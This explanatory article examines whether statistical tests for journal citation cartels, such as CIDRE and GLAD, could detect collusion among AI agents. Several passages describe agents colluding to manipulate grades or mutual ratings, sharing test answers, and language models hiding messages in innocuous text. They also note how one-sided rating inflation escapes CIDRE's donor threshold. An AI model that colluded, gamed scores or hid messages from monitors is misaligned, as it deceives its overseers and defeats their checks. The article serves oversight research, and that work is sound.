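# Can the methods that expose citation cartels detect collusion among AI agents?

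## What is a citation cartel, and what would be its counterpart among AI agents?

A citation cartel is a group of journals or authors that cite one another more than their subjects warrant in order to raise their scores, usually the Journal Impact Factor. The data company Clarivate publishes this score each June in its Journal Citation Reports. According to Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that follows retractions and misconduct in science, many institutions treat it as an indicator of a journal's quality. Outsiders rarely see the agreement behind a cartel, so statisticians search the citation network for journals that cite each other far more than expected from their size and subject.

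Groups of AI agents that collude might leave a similar trace. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools over many steps to complete a task. Developers run agents in groups, let them exchange messages or rate one another's work, and grade the results. Agents that can influence their own grades can also collude to manipulate them, so people who monitor thousands of agents would like a test that identifies suspicious groups from the record alone. Whether the tests built for journals can do this depends on how similar the two situations are.

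### The impact factor and how to inflate it

Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026) defines a journal's impact factor as the number of citations it receives in one year to items it published in the two previous years, divided by the number of citable items (articles and reviews) it published in those two years. A journal that published ten articles over 2023 and 2024, and received eight citations to them in 2025, has an impact factor of 8/10, or 0.8.

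Suppose another journal prints a single review with ten references to those articles. The numerator rises to 18 and the impact factor to 1.8, more than double. Ten more citations would make almost no difference to a large journal with 4,806 citations to 1,015 items, whose impact factor would still round to 4.7. The references don't lower the citing journal's own impact factor, because they don't enter its fraction. Only references to items from the last two years count, so anyone who wants to raise the score has to cite recent items. An unusual concentration of references to those two years is one of the signs that Clarivate looks for.

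The simplest way for a journal to inflate its score is self-citation, or citing its own recent items. Every journal does this to some degree. The extreme case in Clarivate's *Journals Suppressed from 2024 JCR Data (2025 release)* (2025) is a Russian journal of media education that supplied 92% of the citations counted in its own score. Self-citation is fairly easy to spot because it shows up in a single journal's figures.

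In citation stacking, a donor journal sends concentrated citations to a recipient journal, which raises the recipient's impact factor. Clarivate named two such pairs in 2025. *Genetic Resources and Crop Evolution* supplied 31% of the citations counted in the impact factor of the *Asian Journal of Agriculture and Biology*, and 83% of all its citations to that journal fell within the two-year window that the impact factor covers. *Applied Organometallic Chemistry* supplied 17% of the citations counted for *Chemical Methodologies*, and 87% of its citations to that journal fell within the window.

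Citation stacking is one heavy link from a donor journal to a recipient, while a citation cartel is a group that may contain one such link or many. Many writers use the terms interchangeably, but it helps to distinguish them. If journal A cites B, B cites C and C cites A, all three gain even though no two of them cite each other. For this reason, Kojaku, Livan and Masuda (2020), in *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks*, built an algorithm called CIDRE to find whole groups. They count donors as members even though a donor has no apparent direct benefit, because in some known cases the donor and recipient shared a publisher or an editor.

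### From a warning to a yearly list

Georg Franck, a theorist of the "economy of attention", wrote about citation cartels in a 1999 essay in *Science* on how researchers compete for attention. In a well-known early case that came to light in 2011, two papers cited one journal so many times that its impact factor rose by 25%, according to Kojaku and colleagues. In 2013 a Brazilian citation scheme drew wide attention to citation stacking, according to *Can open citation data detect citation stacking?* (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026). *Journals Guilty of Citation Inflation* (Palmer, 2013) reported that Thomson Reuters left a record 66 journals off its Journal Citation Reports that year for self-citation and stacking.

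Clarivate calls this withholding "suppression". For one year, the journal stays in the company's index but has no impact factor. The number of suppressed journals varies a lot from year to year. The Scholarly Kitchen (2018), a blog on academic publishing, counted 20 in 2018, 14 for self-citation and six for stacking. Retraction Watch (2024) gives 33 for self-citation in 2020, then totals of ten in 2021, three in 2022, four in 2023 and 17 in 2024. The 2025 release had 20, four of them for stacking. The latest release, of June 2026, had eight, which Nandita Quaderi, the editor-in-chief of Clarivate's Web of Science, confirmed in an interview with *China Science Daily* (张, 2026, *南迪塔·夸德里：科研评价改革，需警惕不正当激励*). About half of the eight were probably stacking cases, since Mohasel Arjomandi counts eight journals listed for stacking in the 2025 and 2026 releases together.

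These counts are a poor measure of how common the practice is. The 2024 jump came partly from 7,200 journals that Clarivate had newly included, and the company changed its method for self-citation in 2020. Being on the list also doesn't establish guilt. "We do not presume a motive," a spokesperson told Retraction Watch. Clarivate certifies that a journal's citations fall outside the normal range for its subject category and distort its score, without having to show that there was any agreement.

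Accusing a group of being a cartel calls for caution because researchers in one field cite each other simply because they work on the same things. Iztok Fister Jr, one of three researchers who published an early algorithm for finding cartels, told Retraction Watch that the line between a research field and a cartel is often "very thin". He thought an exact definition "quite impossible" and wanted experts to read the papers before anyone accused a group. He looked for a small number of journals and authors, and for editors who sit on several of those journals' boards.

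The size of a journal's gain in impact factor is not enough to distinguish a cartel from a sensible editorial rule. In one crystallography group that Kojaku and colleagues detected, two journals cited a single paper in a third journal 594 times in 2017. Without the group's citations to that paper, the third journal's impact factor would have been 22% lower, an effect about as large as that of the 2011 case. But the paper describes a widely used program for working out crystal structures, and the two citing journals told authors who used the program to cite the paper.

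### Agents, shared metrics and collusion

A shared metric is a score by which several journals or agents are judged and which they can influence. Examples include a journal's impact factor, the ratings that agents give one another on a trading platform, and scores on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test problems. Journals and agents face the same temptation to manipulate these scores, because that can be easier than doing the work the scores are supposed to measure.

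Collusion here means coordination that gives its members an advantage unintended by those who set the task or the score. The usual definition is narrower. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes collusion as a coordinated departure from rules or norms to gain an advantage at others' expense. The broader definition suits agents better because the people who set a task often haven't written down the rule that the agents got around, and it may be hard to say who was harmed.

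Under this definition, whether agents are colluding depends on what the people in charge wanted. Two agents who share answers on a test are colluding if they were told to work separately, but not if they were told to work as a team, even though their messages may be identical in both cases. Idowu and colleagues call this the boundary problem and count it among the open difficulties of policing agents. A milder form of it arises when a citation test is applied to the crystallography journals.

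Collusion can also be explicit or tacit. Explicit collusion involves communication, such as a secret meeting or a coded message. In tacit collusion, the parties coordinate by watching each other's moves without communicating, so there are no messages to examine. Idowu and colleagues cite a simulation in which pricing programs, each learning on its own, came to charge more than competition would have allowed, though nobody had programmed them to collude and they had no way to communicate. As an example of explicit collusion, they cite experiments in which language models hid messages to each other inside text that looked ordinary and harmless.

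The comparison with journals depends heavily on which records of the agents' behaviour are available. The three kinds that recur are ratings, messages and answers to a test.

| | Journals | Agents that rate one another | Agents that exchange messages | Agents that take a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Node** | A journal | An agent's account | A running agent | An agent, or one of its attempts |
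| **Link** | Citations from one journal to another's recent items | Ratings from one agent to another | Messages from one agent to another | Answers that two agents have in common, above all wrong ones |
| **Score** | Journal Impact Factor | Average rating or reputation | The grade for the task | The test score |
| **Gain** | A higher impact factor and rank | More trust, and more work or trade | A better grade than honest work would earn | A better score than each would reach alone |
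| **Innocent reason for a link** | A common subject | Frequent dealings and good service | Division of labour | The same underlying model or training data |
| **Who labels the cases** | Clarivate, in a yearly public list | The platform's operator, if it investigates | The developer or an outside evaluator who reads the logs | The test's makers, or experimenters who planted the collusion |

Ratings are the closest counterpart to citations. Like a citation, a rating goes from a donor to a recipient and directly changes the recipient's score. A message doesn't directly change a score, and it may contain a stolen answer or a harmless progress report, which can't be distinguished by counting messages. Matching answers are even less like citations because the link between them has no direction. If two agents make the same ten mistakes, their answers alone don't show which one copied the other,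 or whether either did.

### Five terms for judging a test

A *null model* is a statistical description of the links expected if nobody were colluding. The *false positive rate* is the share of innocent cases that a test flags. *Recall* is the share of guilty cases that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are guilty. The *base rate* is the share of all examined cases that are guilty.

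The recorded base rate for journals is tiny. Clarivate suppressed eight of the 22,643 journals covered by its *Journal Citation Reports 2026* (2026), or roughly one in 2,800, and even fewer for stacking. Undetected cases would raise the rate by an unknown amount, though Fister also thought that only a minute fraction of researchers take part in cartels. Most studies of these tests use Clarivate's list as a proxy for the truth, so the journals they count as guilty are often simply those on the list.

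### What would have to hold for agents too

The citation tests can work on AI agents only if certain assumptions behind the tests also hold for agents. At least five of these assumptions seem to matter, and none of them is safe to make.

The tests need nodes that stay the same long enough to build up a history. A journal keeps its name for decades, but an agent's operator can copy it, alter it slightly or restart it with almost no effort, and Idowu and colleagues ask at what point a modified agent counts as a new one. The node can also be the wrong unit of analysis. In one group of five engineering journals that Kojaku and colleagues examined, a single author had written 23 of the 63 papers behind the group's internal citations, and those papers gave 313 citations to the author's own earlier work. Much of the apparent favouritism among the five journals therefore came from one person. Someone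 who runs fifty agents under fifty names could produce the same pattern much more easily.

The collusion must also pass through links that somebody records. Journals are an unusually favourable case, because a citation raises the impact factor only if Clarivate can count it, so colluders have to publish the evidence. Ratings, too, must be recorded to have an effect, but agents can send messages through a channel that nobody logs, or collude without messages. Even the journal record is incomplete for people outside Clarivate. When Mohasel Arjomandi rebuilt the citation network from open data, the reference lists of several known stacking donors were missing.

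The methods also require innocent links to follow a pattern regular enough for a null model to capture. Journals fall into research fields that change slowly, but the traffic among agents depends on their assigned task and may look quite different an hour later when the task changes.

Similarity is much weaker evidence of contact between agents than between journals. Two journals with no dealings and no common subject have little reason to cite the same obscure paper, whereas two agents that have never been in contact may well give the same odd answer if both run on the same model. A null model that ignores this common origin will produce many false positives.

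Finally, measuring a test's recall or precision requires knowing which cases are real. Clarivate's list is imperfect, but it is public and goes back to 2007. By 2019 it held 227 journals, 55 of them suppressed for citations between pairs. There seems to be no comparable list for AI agents. Researchers can instead instruct some agents to collude and check whether a test finds them. They then know exactly which agents are guilty, but only of the kind of collusion they thought to ask for.

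## How do the tests that expose citation cartels work?

The simplest test for citation stacking flags a journal if its largest outside donor supplied at least a set percentage of the citations that count towards its impact factor in one year. Clarivate gave percentages of this kind, 31% and 17%, for its two stacking pairs of 2025. The company doesn't disclose its full procedure, but Kojaku and colleagues report that its stated criteria also include a journal's ranking and how long it has been publishing.

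A percentage limit is easier to reach for a journal with few citations. A journal with 20 counted citations reaches a limit of 43% once nine of them come from one donor, and a single review article could supply nine. A journal with 2,000 would need 860. Mohasel Arjomandi applied a 43% limit to nine years of data on 29,611 journals, and it flagged 6% of the smallest tenth and 0.2% of the largest tenth. He also tried a rule that flags a journal only if one donor supplies at least 50 citations and at least 15% of the journal's total. The 50-citation minimum removes the smallest cases, but the rule still applies the same limits to every pair of journals. If only two journals in the world covered Baltic archaeology, each might well get a third of its citations from the other without colluding.

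### Why dense groups are a poor signal

Another early idea was to search for whole groups. In network science, a "community" is a set of nodes with many more links to each other than to outsiders. The standard algorithms for finding communities, Louvain and Leiden, try different ways of dividing a network and keep the one in which the number of links inside groups most exceeds the number expected by chance.

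In *Toward the Discovery of Citation Cartels in Citation Networks*, Fister, Fister and Perc (2016) applied this idea to cartels. They define a cartel as a group of authors who cite one another out of proportion to how much they cite other groups on the same subject. Their proposed procedure is much cruder than this definition. It is a database query that returns every pair of authors with more than ten citations between them. One version covers authors who have never written together, and another covers co-authors. The threshold can also be a ratio, such as the share of one author's citations that come from the other. Neither version compares the pair with other authors on the same subject, so the query leaves out the part of the definition that would separate a cartel from a research field. Fister and colleagues tested it only on an artificial network, where they found the cartels easily.

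Research fields are also dense groups, and they are regular enough that researchers use community detection to classify them, as *A Graph Approach to the Academic Publishing Network* (2026) notes. Running such an algorithm on journal citations should therefore return fields such as crystallography and veterinary science, with any cartels somewhere inside them.

Kojaku and colleagues tested whether community detection finds the journal groups that Clarivate suppressed. They merged Clarivate's overlapping suppressed pairs into 22 groups and ran three community-detection algorithms on the journal network. A community counted as a match if it shared at least two journals with a suppressed group and those journals made up at least half of the community. No community matched, and in the closest one only 1.2% of the journals belonged to a suppressed group.

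That matching rule gives large communities low scores, since a community of 200 journals that contained an entire cartel of four would score only 2%. So the researchers also made two of the algorithms produce tiny communities, with at most five journals in one case and three on average in the other, but still found no matches.

Measuring how far a group's internal citations exceed chance doesn't help much if the calculation of chance ignores research fields. In *Trust-Aware Citation Cartel Ranking in Scholarly Knowledge Graphs*, Gupta, Udandarao and Bandi (2026) divided a network of 500,000 computer science papers into Louvain communities and ranked the communities by suspicion. The top-ranked community has 1,079 papers and 8,603 internal citations, 254 times the number expected from how often its papers cite and are cited.

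By the usual formula for this expectation, that ratio means only that about two-thirds of the community's citations stay inside it. The second-ranked community, with 22,125 papers, keeps about nine-tenths of its citations inside but has just 29 times the expected number. Its ratio is lower, even though it is more closed, because a larger group would receive more internal citations by chance. A high ratio may therefore simply identify a small specialty. Gupta and colleagues offer the ranking only as a list for human auditors to work through.

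### What the block model expects

CIDRE, short for "citation donors and recipients", is an algorithm by Kojaku and colleagues. It first estimates how much two journals would cite each other given their fields and sizes. Only citations beyond that estimate can put a journal under suspicion.

The researchers took 48,821 journals from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of scientific papers, and built a separate network for each year from 2000 to 2019. Each node is a journal. The link from journal *i* to journal *j* has a weight *W*, the number of citations from *i*'s papers of that year to *j*'s papers of the previous two years. The weights therefore include only citations that can raise an impact factor.

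The null model is the degree-corrected stochastic block model, or block model for short. It sorts journals into blocks, which are sets of journals that tend to cite, and to receive citations from, the same parts of the network. Nobody supplies subject labels. The fitting procedure infers both the blocks and their number from the citations, and the result roughly reproduces research fields. Once the blocks are fixed, the expected weight of the link from *i* to *j* is

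$$\lambda_{ij} = \Lambda_{g_i g_j} \times \frac{s_i^{\text{out}}}{S_{g_i}^{\text{out}}} \times \frac{s_j^{\text{in}}}{S_{g_j}^{\text{in}}}$$

Here $s_i^{\text{out}}$ is the number of citations that journal *i* gives in the year, and $s_j^{\text{in}}$ is the number that journal *j* receives. $\Lambda_{g_i g_j}$ is the number of citations from *i*'s block to *j*'s block. The denominators are the total citations that *i*'s block gives and the total that *j*'s block receives.

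The formula divides up all the citations that flow from one block to the other. If journal *i* gives 2% of its block's outgoing citations and journal *j* receives 5% of its block's incoming citations, the expected weight of the link from *i* to *j* is 5% of 2% of that flow, or 0.1%. The model is called "degree-corrected" because it uses these two shares. Without them, the model would predict the same number of incoming citations for every journal in a block, and large journals would look suspicious just because they are large.

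Kojaku and colleagues fit the blocks once, to all twenty years of citations combined, but calculate the expected weights separately for each year. The total number of citations keeps growing, so a single set of expected weights would make recent citation counts look excessive.

Mohasel Arjomandi ran a similar test with and without the blocks to measure how much they contribute. With the blocks, it flagged 3.4% of journals at least once between 2015 and 2023. When he put all journals into a single block, so that only their size mattered, it flagged 11.6%. Most of the difference presumably comes from ordinary citations within fields, which aren't accounted for in a model without fields.

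The blocks are less stable than the formula makes them look. Mohasel Arjomandi fitted the model six times to the same network of 85,437 journals and got between 2,131 and 2,912 blocks, or roughly 30 to 40 journals per block. The fits also grouped the journals differently, with agreement between 0.44 and 0.54 on a scale where 1 means identical blocks and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The results vary because the model is fitted with a random search that runs in parallel on several processors and doesn't settle on the same answer each time.

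CIDRE's final groups depend less on the blocks than this suggests. When two fits were compared, 93% of the groups in one had a counterpart in the other, and typically 85% of the journals that appeared in either set of groups appeared in both.

A cartel can also influence the standard that the test applies to it, because its citations count toward the flow between blocks and the journals' own totals. A small cartel has little effect in a block with many citations, but one that dominates a block with few citations raises the block's internal flow and therefore the model's expected weight between the cartel's members.

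### From excessive links to suspicious groups

CIDRE next compares each observed weight with its expected weight. The block model treats the number of citations from *i* to *j* as a Poisson variable, the standard description of how many independent events occur when their average number is known. From this, CIDRE calculates a p-value, the probability that the null model would produce a link at least as heavy as the observed one:

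$$p_{ij} = 1 - \sum_{w=0}^{W_{ij}-1} \frac{\hat\lambda_{ij}^{\,w} \, e^{-\hat\lambda_{ij}}}{w!}, \qquad \hat\lambda_{ij} = \max(1, \lambda_{ij})$$

The second expression raises any expected weight below 1 to 1. Most pairs of journals are almost unrelated, and their expected weight may be 0.001. Without the minimum, a single stray citation between them would have a p-value of about 0.001 and might count as excessive. With the minimum, a single citation has a p-value of 0.63, and eight citations have a p-value of about 0.00001.

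Even very small p-values turn up by chance when there are enough links. In a network with a million links, a plain cutoff of 0.01 could flag up to 10,000 of them even if nobody had done anything unusual. CIDRE therefore applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It ranks the *M* links by p-value, from smallest to largest, and compares the one at rank $\ell$ with $0.01\,\ell/M$. It finds the last rank where the p-value is no larger than this limit and accepts every link up to that rank. With a million links, the limit is 0.00000001 for the first link and 0.00001 for the thousandth. The correction keeps the expected share of chance results among the accepted links to 1%.

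That 1% covers only links that are heavy by luck, under a model that treats every citation as an independent event, so it is not the share of innocent journals among those accepted. Real citations arrive in batches. One bibliography or review can contain a hundred of them, so honest counts vary more than a Poisson variable would.

A statistically significant excess can also be small in proportion. If 1,000 citations are expected between two large journals, 1,200 is far more than a Poisson distribution would plausibly produce, but only a fifth more than expected.

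The remaining steps test the size and timing of the excess. A link counts as excessive only if more than half of all the citations that *i* gave that year to *j*'s earlier papers went to papers published within the two-year window. A journal that cites another journal's older papers as often as its new ones does not meet this condition, however heavy the link.

CIDRE then gives each journal two scores within a group *U* of journals:

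$$\text{donor score} = \sum_{j} \frac{h_{ij} W_{ij}}{s_i^{\text{out}}}, \qquad \text{recipient score} = \sum_{j} \frac{h_{ji} W_{ji}}{s_i^{\text{in}}}$$

Both sums run over the other journals *j* in the group, and *h* is 1 for an excessive link and 0 for any other. The donor score is the share of a journal's outgoing citations that go to other members of the group along excessive links. The recipient score is the share of its incoming citations that come from other members along such links. Self-citations don't count as excessive. All citations on an excessive link enter the scores, including those expected under the null model.

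At the start, *U* contains every journal in the network. CIDRE removes each journal whose donor score and recipient score are both below 0.15. These removals lower the scores of journals that had excessive links with the removed ones, so CIDRE recalculates the scores and removes any journal that now has both below 0.15. It repeats this until there are no more journals to remove. The remaining journals form separate clusters, with excessive links connecting the journals within each one. CIDRE treats each cluster with at least 50 citations among its members as a suspicious group.

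Kojaku and colleagues took the 0.15 threshold from Clarivate's list, on which every suppressed recipient had received at least 15% of its citations from its donors. They use the same threshold for donors, although the list gives no similar support for it. Raising the threshold can also rank the groups, because the looser ones break up first. An investigator with little time can start with the groups that remain at the highest thresholds.

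### A worked example

Suppose a donor journal gives 500 citations in a year and a recipient journal receives 600, counting only citations within the two-year window. The donor's block gives 100,000 citations in total, the recipient's block receives 90,000, and 30,000 flow from the first block to the second. The expected weight of the link is

$$\lambda = \frac{500 \times 600 \times 30{,}000}{100{,}000 \times 90{,}000} = 1$$

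The donor gives the recipient 120 citations. If the average is 1, the probability of 120 or more is about 5 in 10²⁰⁰, which remains significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction in a network of any realistic size. If the donor also gives the recipient's older papers 30 citations, then 120 of 150, or 80%, fall within the window, and the link is excessive.

The donor score is 120/500 = 0.24 and the recipient score is 120/600 = 0.20. Both are above 0.15, so neither journal drops out. The 120 citations between them exceed the minimum of 50, so CIDRE reports the pair as a group.

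The same 120 citations can lead to a different result if the surroundings change, as two variations on these invented numbers show.

| | Original pair | Same pair in a narrow specialty | Larger donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Donor's outgoing citations** | 500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| **Recipient's incoming citations** | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| **Citations from the donor's block to the recipient's** | 30,000 | 1,600 | 30,000 |
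| **Total given by the donor's block** | 100,000 | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| **Total received by the recipient's block** | 90,000 | 2,000 | 90,000 |
| **Expected weight** | 1 | 120 | 10 |
| **Observed weight** | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| **Excessive link?** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Donor score** | 0.24 | 0 | 0.024 |
| **Recipient score** | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| **Result** | Group reported | No group | No group |

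In the narrow specialty, both journals belong to one small block, and 80% of the block's citations go to journals within it. The expected weight is exactly 120, so there are no excess citations to explain. A simple rule that flags any journal receiving more than 15% of its citations from one donor would have flagged the recipient, which receives 20% from one donor.

CIDRE misses the larger donor for a less satisfactory reason. It detects the donor's link to the recipient, which is still twelve times heavier than expected, and the recipient depends on the donor just as much as before. But 120 citations are a tiny part of the 5,000 that the donor gives, so its donor score is far below 0.15 and CIDRE removes it from the group. The recipient then has no excessive link left within the group, so its score falls to zero and CIDRE removes it too.

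Kojaku and colleagues found 12 of the 22 suppressed groups with these settings, but the method can miss a small journal that depends on a large one for citations. Mohasel Arjomandi's variant avoids this problem by leaving out the search for groups. It keeps the test for excessive links and flags any journal that receives at least 50 citations, and at least 15% of its total, through such links. Because it examines one recipient at a time, it no longer identifies which journals form a ring.

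CIDRE does not use the text of papers or author names, only a table of how much each node gave to every other node. Kojaku and colleagues suggest that it could also look for manipulated ratings on shopping platforms, and ratings among AI agents would fit into the same kind of table. The rule about the two-year window would be harder to transfer, because it has no counterpart where ratings count permanently. The blocks would also be harder to transfer, because they are based on twenty years of citations and a platform for agents may have only weeks of ratings.

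### Methods that learn from examples

CIDRE starts from a theory of what honest citation looks like and needs no known examples of cartels. Other researchers train a model on citations already labelled as normal or anomalous. Such a model can use information that CIDRE does not, especially the text, but what it learns depends on the labels.

The text of papers may help expose cartels. Mohasel Arjomandi compared journal pairs flagged by his variant with similar unflagged pairs. In the flagged pairs, the titles of the citing and cited papers shared less vocabulary, with an average similarity of 0.084 against 0.133 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each citing paper also cited the recipient about twice, compared with 1.3 times in the other pairs. He had selected the pairs by citation counts alone, so the titles are separate evidence that the flagged pairs were odd.

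Liu, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Graph Learning for Anomalous Citation Detection*, built a model called GLAD that judges individual citations. They call a citation anomalous if it meets two conditions. First, the two papers have little in common and the surrounding text gives no clear purpose for the citation. Second, the citing paper contains too many citations that reflect a relationship instead of a scientific need.

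GLAD first represents each paper as a list of numbers based on its abstract, how many works it cites, and how many citations its first author gives and receives. A graph neural network then combines each paper's numbers with those of the papers it is linked to, so that they also reflect the paper's place in the network of linked papers.

The model also uses eight features of the citation itself, including whether it is a self-citation, whether the authors have worked together, whether the first authors come from the same institution, how much of the reference list goes to the cited journal, and whether the cited author had previously cited the citing one. A simple classifier combines all this information to label the citation normal or anomalous. Both kinds of features improved precision, which was 36% higher for GLAD than for a version without the citation features and 44% higher than for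 one without the paper features.

The feature for a citation's purpose is the least reliable. Postgraduate students sorted 1,077 passages into six categories, such as criticism, comparison and use, to train the model to recognise purpose. Pairs of students agreed only moderately, with scores between 0.48 and 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A model trained on their answers is unlikely to be much more reliable than they were.

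Liu and colleagues report an impressive precision of 97% and recall of 85%, but the labels behind these figures are unusual. Of the 4,718 citations in the data, 300 are labelled anomalous, and all 300 come from or point to just eight works. Five of the eight are papers, mostly on regenerative medicine, that journals later retracted. One of these cited 124 papers, 96 of them in the journal *Cell Transplantation*, and two of its four authors were editors of that journal.

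The other three works come from CIDRE's results, and no journal has retracted any of them. One is the crystallography paper about a widely used program, which the program's users had to cite. Another is a set of guidelines for reporting surgical cases, which two journals required authors to cite.

Although Liu and colleagues call the dataset simulated, the citations are real and nobody planted them. It is doubtful whether the ones labeled "anomalous" are misconduct. For the three works from CIDRE, the label is that algorithm's output, and Kojaku and colleagues had warned that the citations it flags may be innocent. The citations to the crystallography program do not meet GLAD's own definition of anomalous, because their purpose is clear. A model trained on these labels learns to repeat CIDRE's mistakes along with its successes, and doing so raises its test score.

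The test conditions also inflate GLAD's results. Its reported accuracy, the share of all citations it classified correctly, is 91%. That is consistent with its reported precision and recall only if about half of the test citations were anomalous, compared with 6% in the full dataset. With the same error rates and 6% anomalous citations, precision would fall from 97% to about 67%. Because so few works supply all the anomalous citations, many of the test cases probably also involved papers that were in the training data.

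Later models use broader networks. In *Anomalous citations detection in academic networks*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) present a method that learns from journals, papers and authors together, and they test it on three datasets of anomalous citations that they constructed themselves. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Systems Frontiers*, look for suspicious groups instead of single citations. According to Mohasel Arjomandi, their framework combines the journal and paper levels in one graph. This could help distinguish a habit that runs through an entire journal from the work of one prolific author, which purely journal-level tests can't do.

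Gupta and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, sort 205,897 citations by purpose. They then trained a cheaper model on those labels and used it to label two million citations. They use the purposes to rank communities, along with internal density, mutual citation and other network features. They treat background and ceremonial citations as superficial.

By that measure, 64% of the labelled citations inside Gupta and colleagues' most suspicious community are superficial. But so are 58% of all the citations they labelled, nearly all of them ordinary background references, so the figure adds little to the case against that community. The labels describe what a citation is for and don't show whether anyone arranged it. Gupta and colleagues compared their ranking with simpler rankings and with random removals of citations, but they didn't test it on any known cartel, so we don't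 know how many cartels it would find.

Better labels exist for the related problem of detecting papers from paper mills, which are businesses that sell fabricated papers. Journals withdraw these papers when they discover them. *A paper mill detection model based on citation manipulation paradigm* (2025) describes graph neural networks trained on the citations around withdrawn papers, combined with the wording of their titles. The labels come from journals' decisions about actual cases, made independently of the model. However, they identify papers that came from a mill, which may not be part of any agreement to exchange citations.

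## How many known cartels do those tests find?

Two studies have checked CIDRE against Clarivate's suppressions. Kojaku and colleagues found 12 of 22 suppressed groups with it. Mohasel Arjomandi ran it in 2026 on newer cases and a different database, and it found none of 15 pairs. Missing data explain much of the difference, but CIDRE also removes large donors, which have been common in recent cases.

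### Twelve of 22 groups

CIDRE reported 184 groups for 2010 to 2019, averaging four journals each. The rule for a match was the same as for the communities. In eight of the 12 matches, suppressed journals made up at least 80% of the reported group, when the rule required only half. Groups of four drawn at random from almost 49,000 journals would almost never match. The three community-detection methods had no matches.

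The matching rule is strict about extra journals, but a group could count as found even if CIDRE missed some of its journals. For example, if Clarivate suppressed four journals and CIDRE reported just two of them as a pair, the group still counted.

CIDRE found 11 of the groups by the year of suppression, ten of those before Clarivate did. It detected seven of them in several of the years before suppression. It detected none more than a year afterward, which Kojaku and colleagues take as a sign that the journals had stopped.

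These early warnings benefit from hindsight. The researchers fitted the blocks to all twenty years of citations at once, so the expected weights for 2012 depend partly on citations from 2018, which an investigator working in 2012 would not have had. The researchers also took the 15% threshold from the same list of suppressions they used to score the algorithm. Neither choice is likely to account for 12 matches, but both may make the algorithm look more accurate than it would in a fresh test.

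The groups that CIDRE missed had far fewer recorded citations between their members. For three of them, the data contained none of the donor's citations to the rest of the group from the three years before the suppression, although Clarivate had suppressed the journals for those citations. The study's database, Microsoft Academic Graph, relied on machine-learning software that sometimes failed to read papers and their reference lists.

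Retracted papers were especially likely to be missing from the database. Clarivate had suppressed one of the groups because of two papers in the donor journal. The journal later retracted both, which is strong public evidence that something was wrong with them, but the database left them out and CIDRE missed the group. When the researchers put the two papers back, CIDRE found the group, which would bring the total to 13 of 22.

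### None of 15 pairs

Clarivate's citation data are closed to outsiders, so Mohasel Arjomandi used OpenCitations, a free index of citations between publications. His January 2024 snapshot holds 1.96 billion citations. He collected the donor–recipient pairs that Clarivate had named for 2018 to 2023 and could identify both journals in 15 of them. He applied the same matching rule as the original study and repeated the analysis with eight fits of the block model. CIDRE reported between 11 and 32 groups a year, but none contained a journal from that year's identified pairs.

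This result understates the algorithm's ability, because the data contained little or no evidence on most of the pairs. In a separate comparison with Clarivate's published figures, Mohasel Arjomandi could match both journals in 13 stacking cases. In four of these, OpenCitations had no reference lists for the donor. In another four, it had some lists, but they contained no citations to the recipient. That left only five cases in which an algorithm could have found citations from the donor to the recipient.

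CIDRE also had two successes that don't count towards the 15. One of its groups for 2015 consisted only of *Applied Clinical Informatics* and *Methods of Information in Medicine*, and one for 2017 consisted only of *Liver Cancer* and *Digestive Diseases*. Clarivate suppressed all four journals for stacking in those years, but didn't name the pairs in its list for that period. The algorithm can evidently find stacking between small journals when the citations are on record.

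### Why large donors disappear

CIDRE missed two pairs from 2023 even though both were well recorded. Their donors were too large, like the one in the last column of the worked example, so CIDRE removed the donors and then the recipients.

A donor doesn't have to be huge for this to happen. If the original donor in that example gave 2,000 citations a year instead of 500, and still sent 120 of them to the recipient, its donor score would be only 0.06, below the threshold of 0.15. CIDRE would miss the pair once the donor gave more than 800 citations a year.

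In the two real pairs, the recipients' scores were high but the donors' scores were far below the threshold:

| | *Optik* to *Ukrainian Journal of Physical Optics* | *Environmental Science and Pollution Research* to *Climate Change Economics* |
|---|---|---|
| **Donor's citations to the recipient that fall within the two-year window** | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| **Excessive link?** | Yes | Yes |
| **Recipient score** | 0.83 | 0.32 |
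| **Donor score** | 0.057 | 0.035 |
| **Result** | No group | No group |

Clarivate sets no comparable condition for donors. Its *Web of Science Journal Citation Reports* (2020), a presentation of its suppression policy, lists four things the company examines in stacking cases. Two are the donor's share of all the recipient's citations and the donor's share of the citations that count towards the impact factor. The others are how strongly the citations concentrate on the two-year window, and whether single papers in the donor journal cite the recipient almost exclusively. None of these depends on how many citations the donor gives to other journals.

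A donor can therefore lose its impact factor over a tiny share of the citations it gives. In Retraction Watch's *Seventeen journals lose impact factors for suspected citation manipulation* (2024), a publisher at Elsevier said that Clarivate suppressed *Resources Policy* over 0.6% of the citations the journal gave. Those citations still gave "a substantial boost" to two small journals.

None of this proves that the missed pairs were cartels. The editor of *Climate Change Economics* told Retraction Watch that his authors cite natural science because the subject requires it, and that he would not change the journal's policy. The editor of the *Ukrainian Journal of Physical Optics* denied any control over *Optik* and said that nobody could clearly prove or rule out stacking, since many authors were involved. But CIDRE dropped these journals because the donors were large, not because of such explanations.

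The algorithm can still catch a large donor journal, because it keeps the journal in the group if at least 15% of the citations the journal receives come from other members. It can find large journals that trade citations, but it misses a large journal that supports a small one and gets little in return. Ratings among AI agents could easily be one-sided in the same way. An agent that rates thousands of others honestly and inflates the scores of three would have a donor score close to zero.

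CIDRE still matched none of the 15 pairs when Mohasel Arjomandi lowered the threshold for donors to 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 or 0.01 while keeping the recipients' threshold at 0.15. Some of the pairs reappeared, but inside much larger groups, because CIDRE puts two journals in the same group if any chain of excessive links connects them. A large donor that stays in the network joins all the journals to which it has such links, and a recipient with two large donors merges their groups.

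The largest group grew from 28 journals at the original setting to 163 at a donor threshold of 0.05 and 3,056 at 0.01. At 0.05, *Optik* and the *Ukrainian Journal of Physical Optics* were in a group of 13 journals, small enough for an investigator to examine by hand. At 0.02, three of the 2023 pairs were in a single group of 345 journals.

### A test that looks only at recipients

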